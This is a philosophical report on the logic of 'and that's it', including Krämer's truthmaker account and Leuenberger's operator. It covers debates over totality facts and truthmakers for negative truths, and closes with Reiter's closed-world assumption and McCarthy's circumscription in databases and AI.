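Leuenberger's T treats two sentences alike whenever they are true in the same worlds. Krämer argues that some subjects need finer distinctions, and one of his examples is the equation x² − 4 = 0. If someone asks for its integer solutions, "2 and −2 are solutions, and that's it" is correct, but "2 is a solution, and that's it" is incorrect because it omits −2.

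But "2 is a solution" and "2 and −2 are solutions" are both necessary truths, so they are true in the same worlds, and Leuenberger's T gives the same result for both. Each completed sentence is true only in worlds that outstrip no others, such as the empty world, which has nothing to do with the equation.

Limiting the operator to mathematics would not help if we still used only possible worlds. A description would then be complete if every mathematical truth held in all the worlds where the description was true. Since mathematical truths hold in every world, even "2 is a solution" would count as complete.

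An operator is hyperintensional if it can give different results for sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds. Krämer argues that "that's it" is such an operator, and he also gives a contingent example. Suppose that Jack had eggs and bacon for breakfast and nothing else. He could describe his breakfast in two ways:

- "I had eggs and bacon, and that's it."
- "I had eggs and bacon, and I either had coffee or didn't have coffee, and that's it."

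The extra words about coffee are a logical truth, so on any account that uses only possible worlds, both answers exclude coffee. But Krämer thinks the longer answer explicitly leaves open whether Jack had coffee.

One could reply that the longer answer only *suggests* that he might have had coffee, and that its literal meaning doesn't leave this open. Krämer has no decisive objection to this reply but finds it implausible. If Jack added that he didn't mean to leave the question open, we could answer that he had done so anyway. The equation is better evidence for finer distinctions, because it doesn't depend on how we interpret such an unusual answer.

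### States instead of worlds

To make these distinctions, Krämer uses truthmaker semantics, which Kit Fine did much to develop. It represents a sentence's meaning by the states that would make it true and those that would make it false. A state is a way for part of the world to be, such as Jack's having had eggs. States can be parts of other states, and any group of states combines into a larger one. States, unlike possible worlds, can be impossible.

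A state makes a sentence true only if all of the state is relevant. The state of its being cold and rainy does not make "it is cold" true, because the rain is irrelevant, although it contains a smaller state that does. Two rules then cover "or" and "and":

- A state makes "A or B" true if it makes A true or makes B true.
- A state makes "A and B" true if it combines a state that makes A true with a state that makes B true.

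Krämer uses truthmakers to distinguish the meanings of sentences, and even false sentences have truthmakers. His logic therefore doesn't depend on whether the world contains a totality fact of the kind Armstrong proposed.

If we treat each item of food as a single state, only one state makes "Jack had eggs and bacon" true. The longer description has two truthmakers, one in which Jack also had coffee and one in which he did not. The descriptions are true in the same worlds but have different truthmakers.

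Krämer then assigns each state a completion, the state that results from adding "and that's it". The completion contains the original state, adds nothing positive, and excludes every positive state that the original lacks. If the completion is possible, it is a whole world, and no other world containing the original state is smaller.

Jack means that breakfast consisted only of eggs and bacon, not that the universe does. Outside fundamental metaphysics, totality operators are typically restricted to some subject matter, as the University of Glasgow project notes. Krämer sketches a restricted version in which the completion excludes only further positive states belonging to the chosen subject, such as breakfast.

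The same approach works for the equation. If the subject is its integer solutions, the completion of "2 is a solution" excludes −2. But −2 is necessarily a solution, so that completion is impossible, and "2 is a solution, and that's it" is false. The completion of "2 and −2 are solutions" is possible because there are no other integer solutions.

Krämer leaves completion undefined and uses it to define positive states. A state is wholly positive if neither it nor any part of it contains anything that could be removed and then restored by completing what remains. For example, "there is an apple and no banana" describes a state that is not wholly positive, because if we removed the absence of the banana, completing the remaining state would put it back. Krämer can then define outstripping as well. One world outstrips another if its positive part includes the other's positive part and more.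 Chalmers and Jackson could instead leave outstripping undefined.

### Two kinds of completion

If only one state makes a sentence true, completing the sentence just means completing that state. Krämer offers two definitions for sentences with several truthmakers:

- Disjunctive: "A, and that's it" is true if the actual world is the completion of *at least one* truthmaker of A.
- Conjunctive: "A, and that's it" is true if the actual world is the completion of *every* truthmaker of A.

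Suppose Bill drank three beers and says, "I had two or three beers, and that's it." He is right on the disjunctive definition, because he had three beers and nothing more, but wrong on the conjunctive definition, because the completion of the state in which he had two beers excludes the third. The disjunctive definition seems closer to ordinary usage here.

We can compare the definitions with Leuenberger's in the world with fruit, assuming that A and B each have one truthmaker. The table lists the worlds where each completed sentence is true.

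| Sentence before "and that's it" | Leuenberger | Krämer, disjunctive | Krämer, conjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | apple | apple | apple |
| A and B | both | both | both |
| A or B | apple, banana | apple, banana | none |
| A, or both A and B | apple | apple, both | none |

On all three definitions, "A and B, and that's it" does not entail "A, and that's it". The definitions differ in how they treat statements containing "or". If T(A) stands for "A, and that's it", then T(A or B) is equivalent to "T(A) or T(B)" on the disjunctive definition and to "T(A) and T(B)" on the conjunctive one. Krämer gives a system of axioms and rules for each definition and proves that each system matches the corresponding models.

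In the gunk example, the completion of a state in which a particular litre of gunk exists is a world with that litre and nothing else, assuming such a world is possible. On the disjunctive definition, "gunk fills some region, and that's it" is true in that world, even though "gunk fills some region" has no minimal world. On the conjunctive definition, it is still never true, because different amounts of gunk have different completions.

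However, the disjunctive definition makes some completed descriptions too easy to satisfy. "Something exists, and that's it" is true of our world, because everything positive in the world, taken together, is one of the states that make "something exists" true. Krämer accepts this result and considers the sentence odd and unhelpful rather than clearly false. But this definition can't replace T in PQTI. If there were ghosts, "something exists, and that's it" would still be true, so its truth doesn't show that the description accounts for everything.

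The conjunctive definition does better, because it makes T(A) true only if A omits nothing except negative truths. Krämer had proposed only the disjunctive version in an earlier essay, "The Whole Truth". In a reply to that essay, Fine also emphasised the appeal of an operator that expresses this kind of completeness. Krämer says that Fine's definition differs slightly from the conjunctive one, but he leaves a comparison for another occasion.

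Inverse monotonicity fails on both of Krämer's definitions, which makes the conjunctive definition awkward for a base description. Suppose there are no ghosts and the conjunctive T(PQI) is true. If we add "there are ghosts or there are no ghosts" to PQI, the completed description becomes false, because some truthmakers of the longer base include ghosts. To avoid this, we would have to remove every redundant alternative of this kind from the base.

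Leuenberger's operator needs no such care, because adding a logical truth to a description does not change which worlds the description is true in. The operator cannot distinguish complete from incomplete answers about mathematics, but this matters little for Chalmers's project if mathematical truths are a priori, since they then follow from any base without the help of T.

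## Totality facts and their rivals

A logic for "and that's it" gives the conditions under which a completed description is true, but not what in the world makes it true. A truthmaker for a statement is a thing whose existence makes the statement true. Lewis (1992), in *Critical Notice*, a review of a book by Armstrong, gives the example of "there are dogs". Any single dog, such as Harry, is enough to make it true. It is harder to find anything that makes "there are no ghosts" true.

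Many philosophers who look for truthmakers accept two principles, which Jago (2014), in *The Cost of Truthmaker Maximalism*, states as follows:

- Maximalism: every truth has a truthmaker.
- Necessitation: if a thing is a truthmaker for a statement, the thing could not exist without the statement being true.

If both are right and there are no ghosts, then our world contains something that could not exist alongside a ghost. Electrons, kangaroos and people don't seem to qualify, since they could all exist in a world with ghosts.

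### Russell's further fact

Bertrand Russell discussed general truths in lectures he gave in London in early 1918. In *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, Russell (1918) uses "fact" to mean whatever makes a statement true or false. Socrates by himself makes no statement true, but the fact of his death makes "Socrates is dead" true and "Socrates is alive" false.

In the opening lecture of *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, Russell imagines a chronicle of every particular fact in the universe. He says it would not describe the universe completely without the further statement that these are all the particular facts there are. He argues for this in the fifth lecture, *General Propositions and Existence*. Like the list of three objects, a list of men, each described as mortal, leaves open whether there are other men. To infer "all men are mortal", we must add "all men are among those I have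 listed". But this premise is itself general, so we can't infer the generalisation from particular statements alone.

Russell concludes that if we know any general truths, we must know some of them without having inferred them. For example, someone who counts the people in a room assumes that they are all visible, though some might be under the tables. Russell also thinks that once we have listed all the atomic facts, which are the simplest particular facts, it is a further fact that there are no others. He considers this fact as objective as the ones on the list.

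The argument about lists concerns only what follows from what, so it can't establish the conclusion about the world by itself. Russell treats the failed inference as a sign that the general fact is a new fact. But he also counts "there are men" as a separate fact, even though we can infer it from "Socrates is a man", so failed inferences can't be his only reason for adding facts. He admits that he doesn't know how to analyse general facts and says there is more to them than the usual logical notation suggests.

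Ludwig Wittgenstein, Russell's former pupil, begins his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* with a similar idea. He writes that the world is the totality of facts, and that the facts, together with "these being all the facts", determine it. This totality also determines everything that is not the case. The wording leaves open whether "these being all the facts" is one more fact. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wittgenstein rejected negative facts because he didn't want the word "not" to stand for a negative element in the world.

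### Molnar's four claims

In *Truthmakers for Negative Truths* (2000), George Molnar presented the problem as four claims that are each plausible. Cheyne and Pigden, in *Negative Truths from Positive Facts*, set them out, in essence, like this:

1. The world is everything that exists.
2. Everything that exists is positive.
3. Some negative claims about the world are true.
4. For every true claim about the world, something that exists makes it true.

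Together they imply that positive things make all negative truths true. This appears to be false, though it is not a contradiction. Suppose there is no hippopotamus in a room. A list of everything in the room would not rule one out unless we added that nothing else was there.

"Positive" here describes things, not sentences, and Jago notes that it isn't clear what Molnar means by it. He therefore asks, more precisely, whether the existence of one thing can guarantee that some other thing, which could have existed, does not. He calls a thing whose existence guarantees this an absence-necessitator. If there are no absence-necessitators, maximalism and necessitation can't both be true.

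Most of the debate concerns negative existentials, and Ross Cameron explains why in *How to be a truthmaker maximalist*. Hugh Mellor had suggested that if some fact S makes a statement true, the statement's negation is true as long as S does not exist. Cameron replies that something other than S could have made the statement true. The negation is true only if *nothing* makes the original statement true, and the claim that nothing does is a negative existential. So if we can explain negative existentials, we can explain other negative truths.

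Philosophers disagree about which claim to give up. Armstrong rejects the second and Lewis the fourth, while Cheyne and Pigden keep all four and accept what follows from them. Stephen Mumford rejects the third. He agrees that it is false that there is a hippopotamus in the room, but denies that it is true that there isn't one. Cheyne and Pigden call this desperate. Mumford's view would also make T pointless, since there would be no negative truths to derive.

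### Armstrong's totality facts

Armstrong holds that the world consists of states of affairs. A state of affairs is a particular thing's having a property, or several things' standing in a relation. He adds a special relation, which Jago writes as Tot. It holds between some things, taken together, and a property:

Tot(s, F) exists if and only if s is the sum of all the things that are F.

Lewis illustrates this with a university department whose members are four people named Bruce and one named Michael. Together, the five bear Tot to the property of being a member of the department. If a sixth person joined, the five would still exist and still be members, but they would no longer bear Tot to that property. Their bearing Tot to it is a totality fact, a state of affairs that therefore can't exist if the department has a sixth member. This totality fact makes "there are no other members" true.

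One totality fact can serve for many negative truths. Lewis describes a world with only three first-order states of affairs, those that don't themselves involve other states of affairs:

- a has the property F.
- b has the property G.
- a stands in the relation R to b.

The totality fact for this world relates these three states of affairs to the property of being a first-order state of affairs. If b were also F, there would be a fourth, and this totality fact would not exist. So the totality fact makes "b is not F" true. For the same reason, it makes true the claims that a is not G, that b does not stand in R to a, and that nothing has any property other than F and G.

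Armstrong concludes that once we accept totality facts, we need no other negative facts. We don't need one fact for the absence of ghosts and another for the absence of unicorns, just as the clause T saves us from denying each separately. His *Totality states of affairs*, a chapter first published in 1997, adds that "higher-order" does not mean otherworldly. A state of affairs is higher-order if, for example, it has other states of affairs as constituents, as he thinks causation does.

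Lewis points out that totality facts conflict with another part of Armstrong's philosophy. Armstrong explains possibility by recombination, which means roughly that anything can exist alongside anything else. If so, we can add a state of affairs to any others and get a possible world. But a totality fact is meant to exclude additions. Armstrong therefore has to make an exception for totality facts, which he introduces to explain absences.

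### Is "no more" a negative fact?

The statement that these are all the facts is equivalent to saying that there are no more facts, which looks negative. Armstrong agrees, and he therefore gives up Molnar's second claim. He thinks that the world contains limits but not absences. On his view, a totality fact is only partly negative, because it also includes all the positive facts that it limits.

In *Something Negative about Totality Facts*, Raimondi (2023) accepts the distinction between partly and fully negative facts but argues that it gives totality facts no advantage. One of his arguments concerns causes. Plato suggested in the *Sophist* that whatever is real can affect things or be affected by them. Matthew Tugby argues that totality facts pass this test. Suppose someone touches a wire carrying 100 milliamperes, and only a larger current would be fatal. The person is burned but survives,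 because the current was 100 milliamperes *and no more*.

Raimondi replies that the current alone caused the burns, and that the fact that there was no more current has no power of its own because it adds nothing to what the current does. Armstrong himself doubts that totality facts give things powers. He defends a weaker test, on which something is real if it makes a difference to the powers of things. If the world had been larger or smaller, he says, events would presumably have gone differently. But absences pass this test too, since a plant may die for lack of water.

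The reply to Tugby seems right. The fact that the current was *at least* 100 milliamperes doesn't explain why the person survived, because a fatal current is also at least 100 milliamperes. The explanation depends on the current being *at most* 100, and "at most" is the negative part of "exactly".

Raimondi also argues that totality facts are less economical than they seem. His example is an office that contains only a chair, a desk and a lamp. The limit "these are all the facts" excludes a red carpet only if the presence of a carpet is not already among those facts. To guarantee this, he argues, we must either assume that there is no carpet, which is what we wanted to explain, or add a separate negative fact for the carpet, another for a giraffe, and so on.

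Armstrong has a good answer to this. The totality fact relates particular facts to a property, so which facts they are is already settled. None of them is the presence of a carpet, because each differs from that fact. Björnsson's *If You Believe in Positive Facts, You Should Believe in Negative Facts* includes such differences in its account of Armstrong's theory. On that account, the truthmaker for "Valerie isn't vigorous" includes the facts about Valerie, the fact that there are no more of them, and the difference between vigour and every property she has. Raimondi's argument works only if each difference counts as a further negative fact, and Armstrong can reply that two things differ simply because of what they are.

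So Armstrong's theory does about as well as the appeal to absences in dealing with causes, and it is still more economical. Björnsson's more serious complaint is that most of the facts about Valerie are irrelevant to whether she is vigorous. If "Valerie is vigorous" were true, it would need only one fact to make it true, so it is odd that its negation should need so many.

### The fact that the total leaves out

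Suppose we list all the facts and then state the further fact that these are all of them. That fact was not on the list, so the list was incomplete. If we add it, we seem to need another totality fact for the longer list, and so on without end.

Jago turns this into a proof that no totality fact can cover all facts:

1. Let s be the sum of all facts.
2. By the definition of Tot, there should be a totality fact Tot(s, being a fact).
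3. This is itself a fact, so it is part of s.
4. But s is a constituent of the totality fact, and therefore also part of it.
5. If each is part of the other, they are identical.
6. They are not identical, because the totality fact also contains Tot and the property of being a fact.
7. So this totality fact does not exist, and Tot does not hold in every case where it should.

Armstrong's totality fact covers only first-order states of affairs. It is not itself a first-order state of affairs, so the total is complete without it. Jago reports that, for Armstrong, there is necessarily exactly one totality fact of this kind. Its existence therefore settles what all the facts are, and no second totality fact is needed.

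Armstrong also denies that the totality fact enlarges the world. He argues in *Reply to Martin* (1997) that if the world is space-time, the totality fact completes space-time rather than adding to it. In a later passage that Raimondi quotes, he says that "no more" is "the rejection of any addition".

The restriction to first-order facts stops the regress, but Jago has two objections. Armstrong accepts that a thing can guarantee a truth without making it true, so he can't assume that the first-order totality fact is the truthmaker for "s is the sum of all facts". More importantly, if Tot holds for hamsters and for first-order facts but not for facts in general, then Tot is not simply the relation of being all the things of a certain kind.

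Chalmers's clause T is similarly restricted, since it concerns only positive truths and is not one itself. The restriction is harmless because T is a sentence, and we can define a sentence however we like. But Armstrong says that Tot is a real relation in the world, so he needs to explain why it has the restriction his theory requires.

### Absences and other negative facts

C. B. Martin, to whom Armstrong was replying in 1997, held that absences are real. This view is attractive because it provides a local truthmaker. The absence of a hippopotamus from the room makes it true that there is no hippopotamus there, and we needn't mention the rest of the universe.

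The main difficulty is saying what an absence is. According to Jago, Martin denies that absences are entities or properties, and Boris Kukso, who defends a similar view, denies that they are objects or states of affairs. But a truthmaker has to exist, and Jago argues that whatever exists is a thing of some kind.

Jago's solution is to identify absences with negative facts. Armstrong holds that a thing and a property can combine to form the fact that the thing *has* the property. Nobody can explain this combination in simpler terms, so Jago and Stephen Barker propose a second, equally basic way of combining them, which forms the fact that the thing *lacks* the property. The fact that there are no Vulcans is then the fact that the property of being a Vulcan lacks the property of having instances.

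For this to work, the property of being a Vulcan has to exist even though nothing has it. Armstrong could not accept this, because he believed only in properties that something has. Anyone who can accept it gets a specific fact for each negative truth, but is also committed to a vast number of such facts.

Björnsson argues that these facts add nothing further to the world. If a ball's being red required a third thing to tie the ball to redness, we would need a fourth thing to connect that tie to the ball and redness, and so on. So we should say that the ball's having the colour involves only the ball and the colour. By the same reasoning, a ball's *lacking* a colour involves only those two things. Similarly, two balls are different from each other without a third thing making them different.

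Björnsson himself raises the obvious objection that the ball and the colour would both exist whether or not the ball had the colour, so their existence alone doesn't seem to guarantee that the ball lacks it. His conclusion that negative facts are no worse than positive ones is persuasive, but one could equally conclude that both kinds are unnecessary.

### Ordinary positive facts

Cheyne and Pigden use the example of Room S223, which contained no hippopotamus during a conference in Sydney on 4 July 2005. They propose that the truthmaker for this negative truth is a large positive fact, the room as it actually was that day. If there had been a hippopotamus in the room, a different fact would have existed instead. So the actual fact guarantees that there was no hippopotamus, even though no list of the room's contents implies it.

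They think that Russell and Armstrong confused facts with descriptions. A description of the room needs a "that's-all" premise before we can infer that there is no hippopotamus in it. But making a sentence true is different from implying it, and the fact itself can make the sentence true without that premise. They quote a similar point from John Heil. "There are five coins" doesn't imply that there are no more than five, and he thinks some philosophers wrongly conclude from this that the world must contain something besides the coins to make it true that there are no more.

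This is a powerful criticism of the step from Russell's argument about inference to his further fact, but it is less clear that Cheyne and Pigden's alternative works. They say that it takes the whole universe as it actually is to make "there are no unicorns" true. Suppose the three-object world had contained a fourth object, with a, b and c exactly as they were. If the smaller universe "as it actually is" would still have existed as part of the larger one, then it doesn't guarantee that there is no fourth object. If it would not have existed, then being "as it actually is" must include having nothing outside it, which is an absence, much like the absence of further stone at the edge of a rock.

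The proposal is more convincing for hippopotamuses than for ghosts. A hippopotamus would have displaced air and so changed the positive facts about each part of the room, whereas a ghost that affects nothing would have left those facts unchanged.

Josh Parsons raised another objection, based on the distance between Charles Pigden's left thumbnail and the president's desk in the White House. If the thumbnail "as it actually is" includes this relation, it could not exist without the desk, and so the thumbnail makes it true that the desk exists. Cheyne and Pigden accept that the thumbnail, with all its relations, is a truthmaker for every contingent truth. They call this banal and point out that many truths also have much smaller truthmakers. Their reply is consistent, but it suggests that making something true must involve more than guaranteeing its truth, because guaranteeing it is so easy.

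An older theory also used positive facts. Raphael Demos, who as a student had heard Russell defend negative facts at Harvard in 1914, argued in 1917 that a negative statement means that some true positive statement is incompatible with the one being denied. For instance, if Valerie is lethargic, she can't be vigorous. But calling two statements incompatible means that they can't *both* be true, which is another negative claim. Björnsson adds that perhaps no particular fact about Valerie is incompatible with her being a schoolteacher.

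### The whole world

Cameron makes explicit the assumption that Cheyne and Pigden seem to need. He holds that a world could not have been different in any way. There could have been a world just like ours plus a ghost, but it would have been a different world. The existence of our world therefore guarantees every truth about it, including "there are no ghosts". Cameron needs only the world, which we already believe in, and no totality relation or absences.

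Cameron's view has the strange consequence, however, that the world could not have contained one more speck of dust, even though many of the things in it could have been different. His reason is that a world is identified by what is true in it, but Jago argues that this reason is inadequate. Jago also asks what makes the theory better than an absurd one, which gives the name PAST to everything that existed before some moment and stipulates that PAST could not have existed in a world that differed from ours in any way. PAST would then guarantee that there are no Vulcans, now or in the future, but nobody would say that it makes this true. Cameron needs a reason to treat worlds this way but not PAST.

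Jonathan Schaffer also takes the world to be the truthmaker, but he rejects the principle of necessitation. As Jago explains his view, the world as a whole is the only fundamental thing, its parts depend on it, and only fundamental things can be truthmakers. Schaffer can therefore allow that our world might have been part of a larger world with a Vulcan in it. Our world would then still have existed, but as a mere part it would not have made anything true. The world's existing *and being a truthmaker* guarantees that there are no Vulcans.

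Jago objects that a cat named Morrissey surely makes "Morrissey exists" true, even though the cat is not fundamental. If parts of the world can be truthmakers, our world could be part of a larger one and still be a truthmaker, so Schaffer loses his guarantee. Even if Jago is wrong about the cat, a truthmaker in Schaffer's sense must not be part of anything larger, so the guarantee comes partly from an absence, as it did with Cheyne and Pigden's universe.

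Another objection is that the whole universe is too large to be the truthmaker for some negative truths. Philosophers often prefer a minimal truthmaker, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as one with no smaller truthmaker for the same truth among its parts or constituents. Cheyne and Pigden defend using the whole universe for "there are no unicorns", because every part of it has to be free of unicorns. That defence doesn't cover Jago's examples, "there are no Vulcans in Sydney" and "there are no Hobbits in London". Intuitively, Sydney makes the first true and London the second, but Cameron and Schaffer give both the same truthmaker.

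### No truthmaker at all

Lewis thinks we should not look for something that makes negative truths true. "There are no arctic penguins" is true because there are no arctic penguins to make it false. Lewis says it is only a manner of speaking to say that a *lack* of penguins makes it true. To say that the sentence is true for lack of counterexamples is just to say that there are no counterexamples.

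In place of truthmakers, Lewis adopts John Bigelow's principle that truth supervenes on being. As Lewis explains it in *Things qua Truthmakers*, two possible worlds can differ in what is true only if something exists in one and not in the other, or if things have different fundamental properties or relations in the two worlds. A world with ghosts differs from ours in what exists, so "there are no ghosts" satisfies the principle without any special thing in our world to make it true.

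This principle still excludes some suspect theories. Phenomenalists, for example, explain unobserved objects by saying what people would have experienced if they had looked. If two worlds could agree in everything that exists and still differ in such truths, the principle rules those truths out. Lewis can reject theories that rely on them without giving up his claim about penguins.

Dodd (2007), in *Negative truths and truthmaker principles*, uses negative truths to argue against truthmaker theory as a whole. The theory's defenders have to find truthmakers for negative truths or explain why these truths are exceptions. Dodd argues that absences and totality facts both fail as truthmakers, and he also finds treating negative truths as exceptions problematic.

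Cheyne and Pigden explain why it causes trouble to exempt negative truths from needing truthmakers. Many truths are partly negative, including "all men are mortal". If Tom, Dick and Harry are the only men, their mortality alone doesn't make this true, because they could have existed alongside an immortal man. If the rest of the truth needs no truthmaker, nothing that exists guarantees that all men are mortal. Similarly, in Elizabeth Anscombe's example, her debt to her grocer depends on her ordering potatoes and their being delivered, but also on the absence of anything that would cancel it.

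Jago argues that exempting negative truths from needing truthmakers would not even avoid absence-necessitators. Suppose that Anna knows that there are no Vulcans. He takes "Anna does not know that there are no Vulcans" to be negative and infers that "Anna knows that there are no Vulcans" is positive, and so needs a truthmaker. Since nobody can know something false, this truthmaker could not exist if there were Vulcans, so it is an absence-necessitator.

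Under the definitions of Chalmers and Jackson, "Anna knows that there are no Vulcans" is not a positive sentence, because adding a Vulcan would make it false. It is not anti-positive either, because adding a knowledgeable Anna to a world without her could make it true. A philosopher who demands truthmakers only for positive truths therefore doesn't have to find one for this sentence. However, many everyday truths will then have no truthmaker, as Cheyne and Pigden complain.

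Dodd's dilemma does not affect Lewis's 1992 position, because Lewis treats negative truths no differently from others. He also denies that there must be a truthmaker for "the ball is red", which he thinks is true because of how the ball is. In *Truth-making and difference-making*, he says that "pigs fly" is true if and only if pigs fly, and similarly for every other statement. The disadvantage of his principle is that it covers only which differences go together. It leaves out the idea that a truth holds *because of* what exists, which is what people who look for truthmakers wanted to explain.

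Lewis himself later explored truthmakers with Gideon Rosen, and they suggested that the truthmaker for "there are no hippos in the lake" is the lake, considered as unaccompanied by hippos. On their view, how we describe a thing affects what counts as essential to it, so the lake under this description could not have had hippos in it. Jago objects that Elvis, considered as unaccompanied by Vulcans, would equally be a truthmaker for "there are no Vulcans", even though Elvis has nothing to do with whether there are Vulcans. Lewis had anticipated this objection and required the relevant similarities to be mostly intrinsic, but Jago argues that Elvis can meet this condition.

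### Grounding non-existence

Some philosophers now ask what *grounds* a negative truth, meaning what it holds in virtue of, without assuming that the answer must be a thing. A natural proposal is that "there are no ghosts" is grounded in the existence of each thing there is, together with the truth that these are all the things. But the truth that these are all the things is itself a negative existential, so we still have to say what grounds it.

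Daniel Muñoz, in *Grounding Nonexistence* (2020), argues instead that negative existentials are *zero-grounded*, though only under certain conditions. The concept comes from Kit Fine, who distinguishes truths that have no ground from zero-grounded truths, which have an explanation that requires no ingredients. Fine compares zero-grounded truths to the empty set, which we form using no members, and ungrounded truths to Socrates, who is not formed from members at all.

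This explains how "there are no ghosts" can fail to be a basic truth even though nothing in the world makes it true. The difficulty is the qualification that it is zero-grounded only under the right conditions. In a world with ghosts, "there are no ghosts" is false, so it can't be zero-grounded there. But if the right conditions are that there are no ghosts, they seem to explain the truth, which is what the ground was supposed to do. A defender of the view has to maintain that a condition can be necessary for an explanation without being part of it.

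*Positive truthmakers for negative truths* (2017) keeps truthmakers but locates them in the falsity of statements. It treats falsity as a basic and positive feature, and holds that the falsity of "the apple is red" makes "the apple is not red" true. This gives each such truth a specific truthmaker. But it seems more natural to explain this in the opposite direction and say that "the apple is red" is false because the apple isn't red.

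### Accepting T without a totality fact

Armstrong can use his totality fact as the truthmaker for T, but we can accept T without accepting that fact. Cheyne and Pigden's reply to Russell applies here, since needing an extra premise doesn't show that the world contains an extra thing. For Lewis, T is true simply because nothing exists beyond what PQI requires.

We can also accept facts but reject totality facts. According to a note in *General and Particular* (2013), Brian Skyrms rejects general facts because they supervene on particular ones. If two worlds have exactly the same particular facts, neither contains a ghost that the other lacks, so either both have ghosts or neither does. This is compatible with Russell's point about the chronicle. Its entries could all be true in two worlds with different particular facts, because one world has facts that the chronicle omits.

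Someone who believes in totality facts has to be careful when using T. In the three-object world, a, b and c bear Tot to the property of being an object, but in the four-object world they don't. If duplicates had to match in this respect, the larger world would contain no duplicate of the smaller one, and in general no world would outstrip any other. Every world where PQI is true would then be minimal, even those with ghosts, so the minimal-world version of T would exclude none of them.

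The entailment version would fail too. If no world outstrips another, every sentence counts as positive, so T would require PQI to imply every truth, which it doesn't. To use either version, someone who believes in totality facts has to ignore them when comparing worlds.

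## Closed-world assumptions in databases and AI

T is a statement about the whole world. Database designers get a similar effect, on a much smaller scale, with a rule for answering questions. An airline's database lists only the flights that exist, but we expect the answer "no" when we ask about a flight that isn't listed. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, the computer scientist Raymond Reiter (1977) examines what justifies that answer and distinguishes two ways of reading a database, which he calls the open-world and closed-world assumptions.

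### A table of flights

Suppose an airline's database knows of three cities, A, B and C, and contains one table:

| From | To |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| B | C |
| C | A |

Is there a flight from A to C? Under the open-world assumption, we give only answers that we can prove from the database. We can't prove that there is such a flight, and we can't prove that there isn't, so the answer is "unknown". Under the closed-world assumption, if we can't prove a basic positive statement, such as Flight(A, C), we infer its negation:

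1. The database contains Flight(A, B), Flight(B, C) and Flight(C, A), and nothing else about flights.
2. Flight(A, C) does not follow from the database.
3. By the closed-world assumption, ¬Flight(A, C). There is no flight from A to C.

Line 2 is about the database and line 3 is about the airline. The step between them is safe only if the database omits no flights, or, as Reiter puts it, if there are no gaps in our knowledge. His example is a table of which teachers teach which students. If we don't know whether a certain teacher has a certain student, we can't show this by leaving the entry out, because the rule would treat the omission as a "no".

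The rule saves a great deal of space. A thousand cities form almost a million ordered pairs, and an airline that serves those cities flies between only a few of the pairs. Reiter also shows that the computer never has to write out the negative statements. To find the teachers who do *not* teach a certain student, it finds those who do and removes them from the list of all teachers.

### All the cities, each counted once

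According to the table, flights leave from A, B and C. It doesn't follow that every city has a departing flight, since there might be a fourth city, D, without one. The closed-world assumption doesn't help, because it adds negations only about things that have names in the database, and D has none. We need a further assumption, domain closure, which for cities is:

∀x (x = A ∨ x = B ∨ x = C)

The abstract of Reiter's *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (1981) lists domain closure, the assumption that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist, beside the closed-world assumption. Taken literally, domain closure would deny that the airline's passengers exist, so we have to restrict it to a particular subject. Reiter did this in 1977 by giving each variable a type, such as city or flight, with its own list of names.

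Reiter's 1981 list also includes the unique name assumption, that different names refer to different things. Counting requires this assumption because domain closure implies only that there are at most three cities. There would be two if A and B were the same city under two names, like Bombay and Mumbai. With both assumptions, there are exactly three. The list of facts about a, b and c at the start of this report already included the fact that they were three different objects, so it lacked only domain closure.

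Even concluding that there is no flight from A to C requires assuming that different names refer to different cities. If A and B were the same city, the flight from B to C would also be a flight from A to C. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* makes this point in its section *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, using a database of three students, Mary, John and Ying. To conclude that Kim is not a student, we need to know that "Kim" is not another name for one of the three.

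Sometimes we want to leave open whether two names refer to the same thing. *Relational Theories with Null Values and Non-Herbrand Stable Models* explains how Reiter did this in 1984 with null values, which are names exempt from the unique name assumption. Suppose a database lists two suppliers, Acme and Foo, and records that *some* supplier provides a certain part. If we call that supplier ω, then ω could be Acme, Foo or a third company.

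### Where the rule breaks

The closed-world assumption can turn a consistent database into an inconsistent one. Suppose that a database contains only the statement "p or q", where p and q are basic positive statements:

1. p does not follow from "p or q", since q might be the true one. So the rule adds ¬p.
2. q does not follow either, so the rule adds ¬q.
3. But ¬p and ¬q together contradict "p or q".

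Reiter proves that this can't happen if the database is consistent and consists of Horn clauses. A Horn clause is a list of alternatives, joined by "or", in which at most one isn't negated. "If p and q, then r" is a Horn clause because it is equivalent to "not p, or not q, or r". "p or q" is not a Horn clause, because neither alternative is negated.

An idea that Reiter credits to Maarten van Emden shows why. We keep only the basic statements that are true in every situation where the database is true. If the database is still true when those are the only true basic statements, the closed-world assumption is safe. For example, if the database contains "if p and q, then r" and we keep both p and q, then r is also true in every such situation, so we keep it too and the clause remains true. But "p or q" is true in one situation where only p holds and in another where only q holds. Neither p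 nor q is true in both, so we keep neither, and "p or q" becomes false.

Being Horn is sufficient for the rule to be safe, but not necessary. If we add p to a database containing "p or q", the rule adds only ¬q, which causes no contradiction. Reiter knew of no exact description of the databases for which the rule is safe.

### Circumscription

The AI researcher John McCarthy proposed a more flexible method. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy (1980) observes that people and programs often have to jump to the conclusion that the only things with a property are the ones they can show to have it. One of his examples is a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, and anyone who tries to solve it assumes there isn't one.

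To circumscribe a predicate, we take all the models of a description, meaning the situations in which it is true, and keep only those where the predicate applies to as little as possible. We discard a model if another model matches it on everything we are holding fixed, but has the predicate applying to only some of the same things. Circumscribing "is a way across the river" leaves the boat as the only way across.

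Minimisation doesn't produce a contradiction when a description contains "or". Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues, in *On the Local Closed-World Assumption of Data-Sources*, consider a source that contains only "a is P or b is P". Minimising P leaves the models where exactly one of a and b is P. *Relational Theories with Null Values* points out that if we don't assume unique names, there are also minimal models in which both are P because a and b are the same thing.

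Reiter's 1984 theories use another method, completion axioms, which say that nothing has a property unless some entry mentions it as a possible case. The methods give different results for "a is P or b is P", assuming that a and b are different:

| Method | Only a is P | Only b is P | Both are P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world assumption | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Closed-world assumption | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
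| Circumscription of P | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
| Completion axioms | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

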